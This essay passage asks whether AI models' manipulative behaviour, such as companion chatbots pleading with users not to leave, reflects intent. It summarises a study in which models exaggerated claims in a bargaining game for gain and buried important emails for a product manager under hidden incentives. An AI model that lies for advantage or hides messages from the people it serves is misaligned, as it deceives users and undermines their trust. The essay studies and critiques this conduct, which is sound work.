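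| The occasion: have some users mention that they always give in when friends beg them to stay | The model adjusts its pleas to the person | It says much the same to anyone who leaves |

Researchers can change a model's training to find out where a behaviour came from, and change its prompt to find out whether the behaviour still serves a goal. These tests can give different answers because a model could, out of habit, keep pleading with users to stay without currently aiming to keep them, much as Adams's rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.

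*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) reports tests of this kind on six models, though not with farewells. In one task, two players each state how much they value a pot of 100 tokens and receive shares in proportion to what they state. If both truthfully say 50, each gets 50, but if one says 150 instead, that player gets 75. A player therefore gains by exaggerating unless there is a penalty. With a penalty of 250, more than the whole pot is worth, the five models that reason before answering almost stopped exaggerating, while the sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, hardly changed.

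The five models lied when the game rewarded lying and stopped when it didn't, as something with an aim would. This is good evidence against the second premise in its broadest form. But the researchers set up the game and its rewards, so the result can't show that the models would seek an advantage over a user on their own account. Zaman and colleagues make no claims about the models' intentions.

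In another task, the models sorted 20 emails for a product manager. Hidden instructions said that messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against their performance. The researchers measured how much more often a model buried important messages on that topic than other messages. Four of the six models did this more as the instructions became more permissive, which would put much of the responsibility on whoever wrote the instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never did it. Llama buried messages on the topic about 20 percentage points more often than others, even when the prompt told it never to let the topic affect its decisions.

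Zaman and colleagues conclude that just stating an incentive in a prompt has little effect, but some models responded much more than the average. In the email task, the average response to the stated incentive was 0.079 on their standardized scale, compared with 0.203 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.187 for Grok 4. The models in the bargaining game presumably also learned about the penalty from text. Whether an incentive is only words may therefore matter less than whether it changes what a model has to do to succeed.

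Researchers would have to repeat the tests for each kind of behaviour, because a model's rank for manipulation on one task barely predicted its rank on another (the average correlation across five of the tasks was .055). A companion chatbot that never pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye might still deny its mistakes. A positive result would not establish malice, since a chess program also changes its moves when the position changes, without malice toward its opponent.

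### The cost of each mistake

People who see malice in a machine that has none may look for the wrong cause. An engineer who thinks the chatbot is covering up its $180 error may not notice that it has no record of how it got the total. A user who believes her companion chatbot resents her may feel guilty or frightened about closing the app. The accusation can also help the company, because it draws attention away from the people who chose the chatbot's training rewards.

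Excusing a harmful design because nobody meant it leaves the design in place for every user. It also rewards companies for not checking what training has taught their models, since a company that checked could no longer say it didn't intend the pleas.

The EU's AI Act tries to deal with this problem by banning certain manipulative techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting people's behaviour, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also uses the word "purposefully". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written about a draft of the law, proposes reading that word in much the same way as Carroll and colleagues define intent, so that it separates a systematic pattern from chance. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could also infer an AI system's intention from its designer's aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the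 foreseeable effects.

Foreseeable effects are a sensible reason to require a company to change its product, but a poor reason to call someone a liar, because people often fail to foresee what they should have. The company can fix the product before anyone settles who is to blame. If an app's pleas keep tired people awake, its maker can remove the pleas whether a manager asked for them or the model learned them from a reward or by copying human goodbyes.

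Blame may also become easier to assign over time. Suppose a company discovers that its model pleads with users who try to leave, and later decides to keep the model because the pleas make sessions longer. The pleas may have begun as an accident of training, but after that decision they are the company's tactic even on Simon's definition, provided that it hides from users why it kept them.
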